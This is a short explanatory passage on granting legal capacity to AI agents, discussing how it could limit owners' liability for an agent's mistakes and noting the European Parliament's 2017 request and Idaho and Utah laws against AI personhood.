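Legal capacity could also let people avoid paying for their agents' mistakes. If Omar's agent were the buyer and had only $100, a wholesaler owed $2,000 could collect no more than that. Companies already limit their owners' liability in a similar way, but they have human directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance, although this would protect the wholesaler just as well if Omar remained the buyer.

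In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI.
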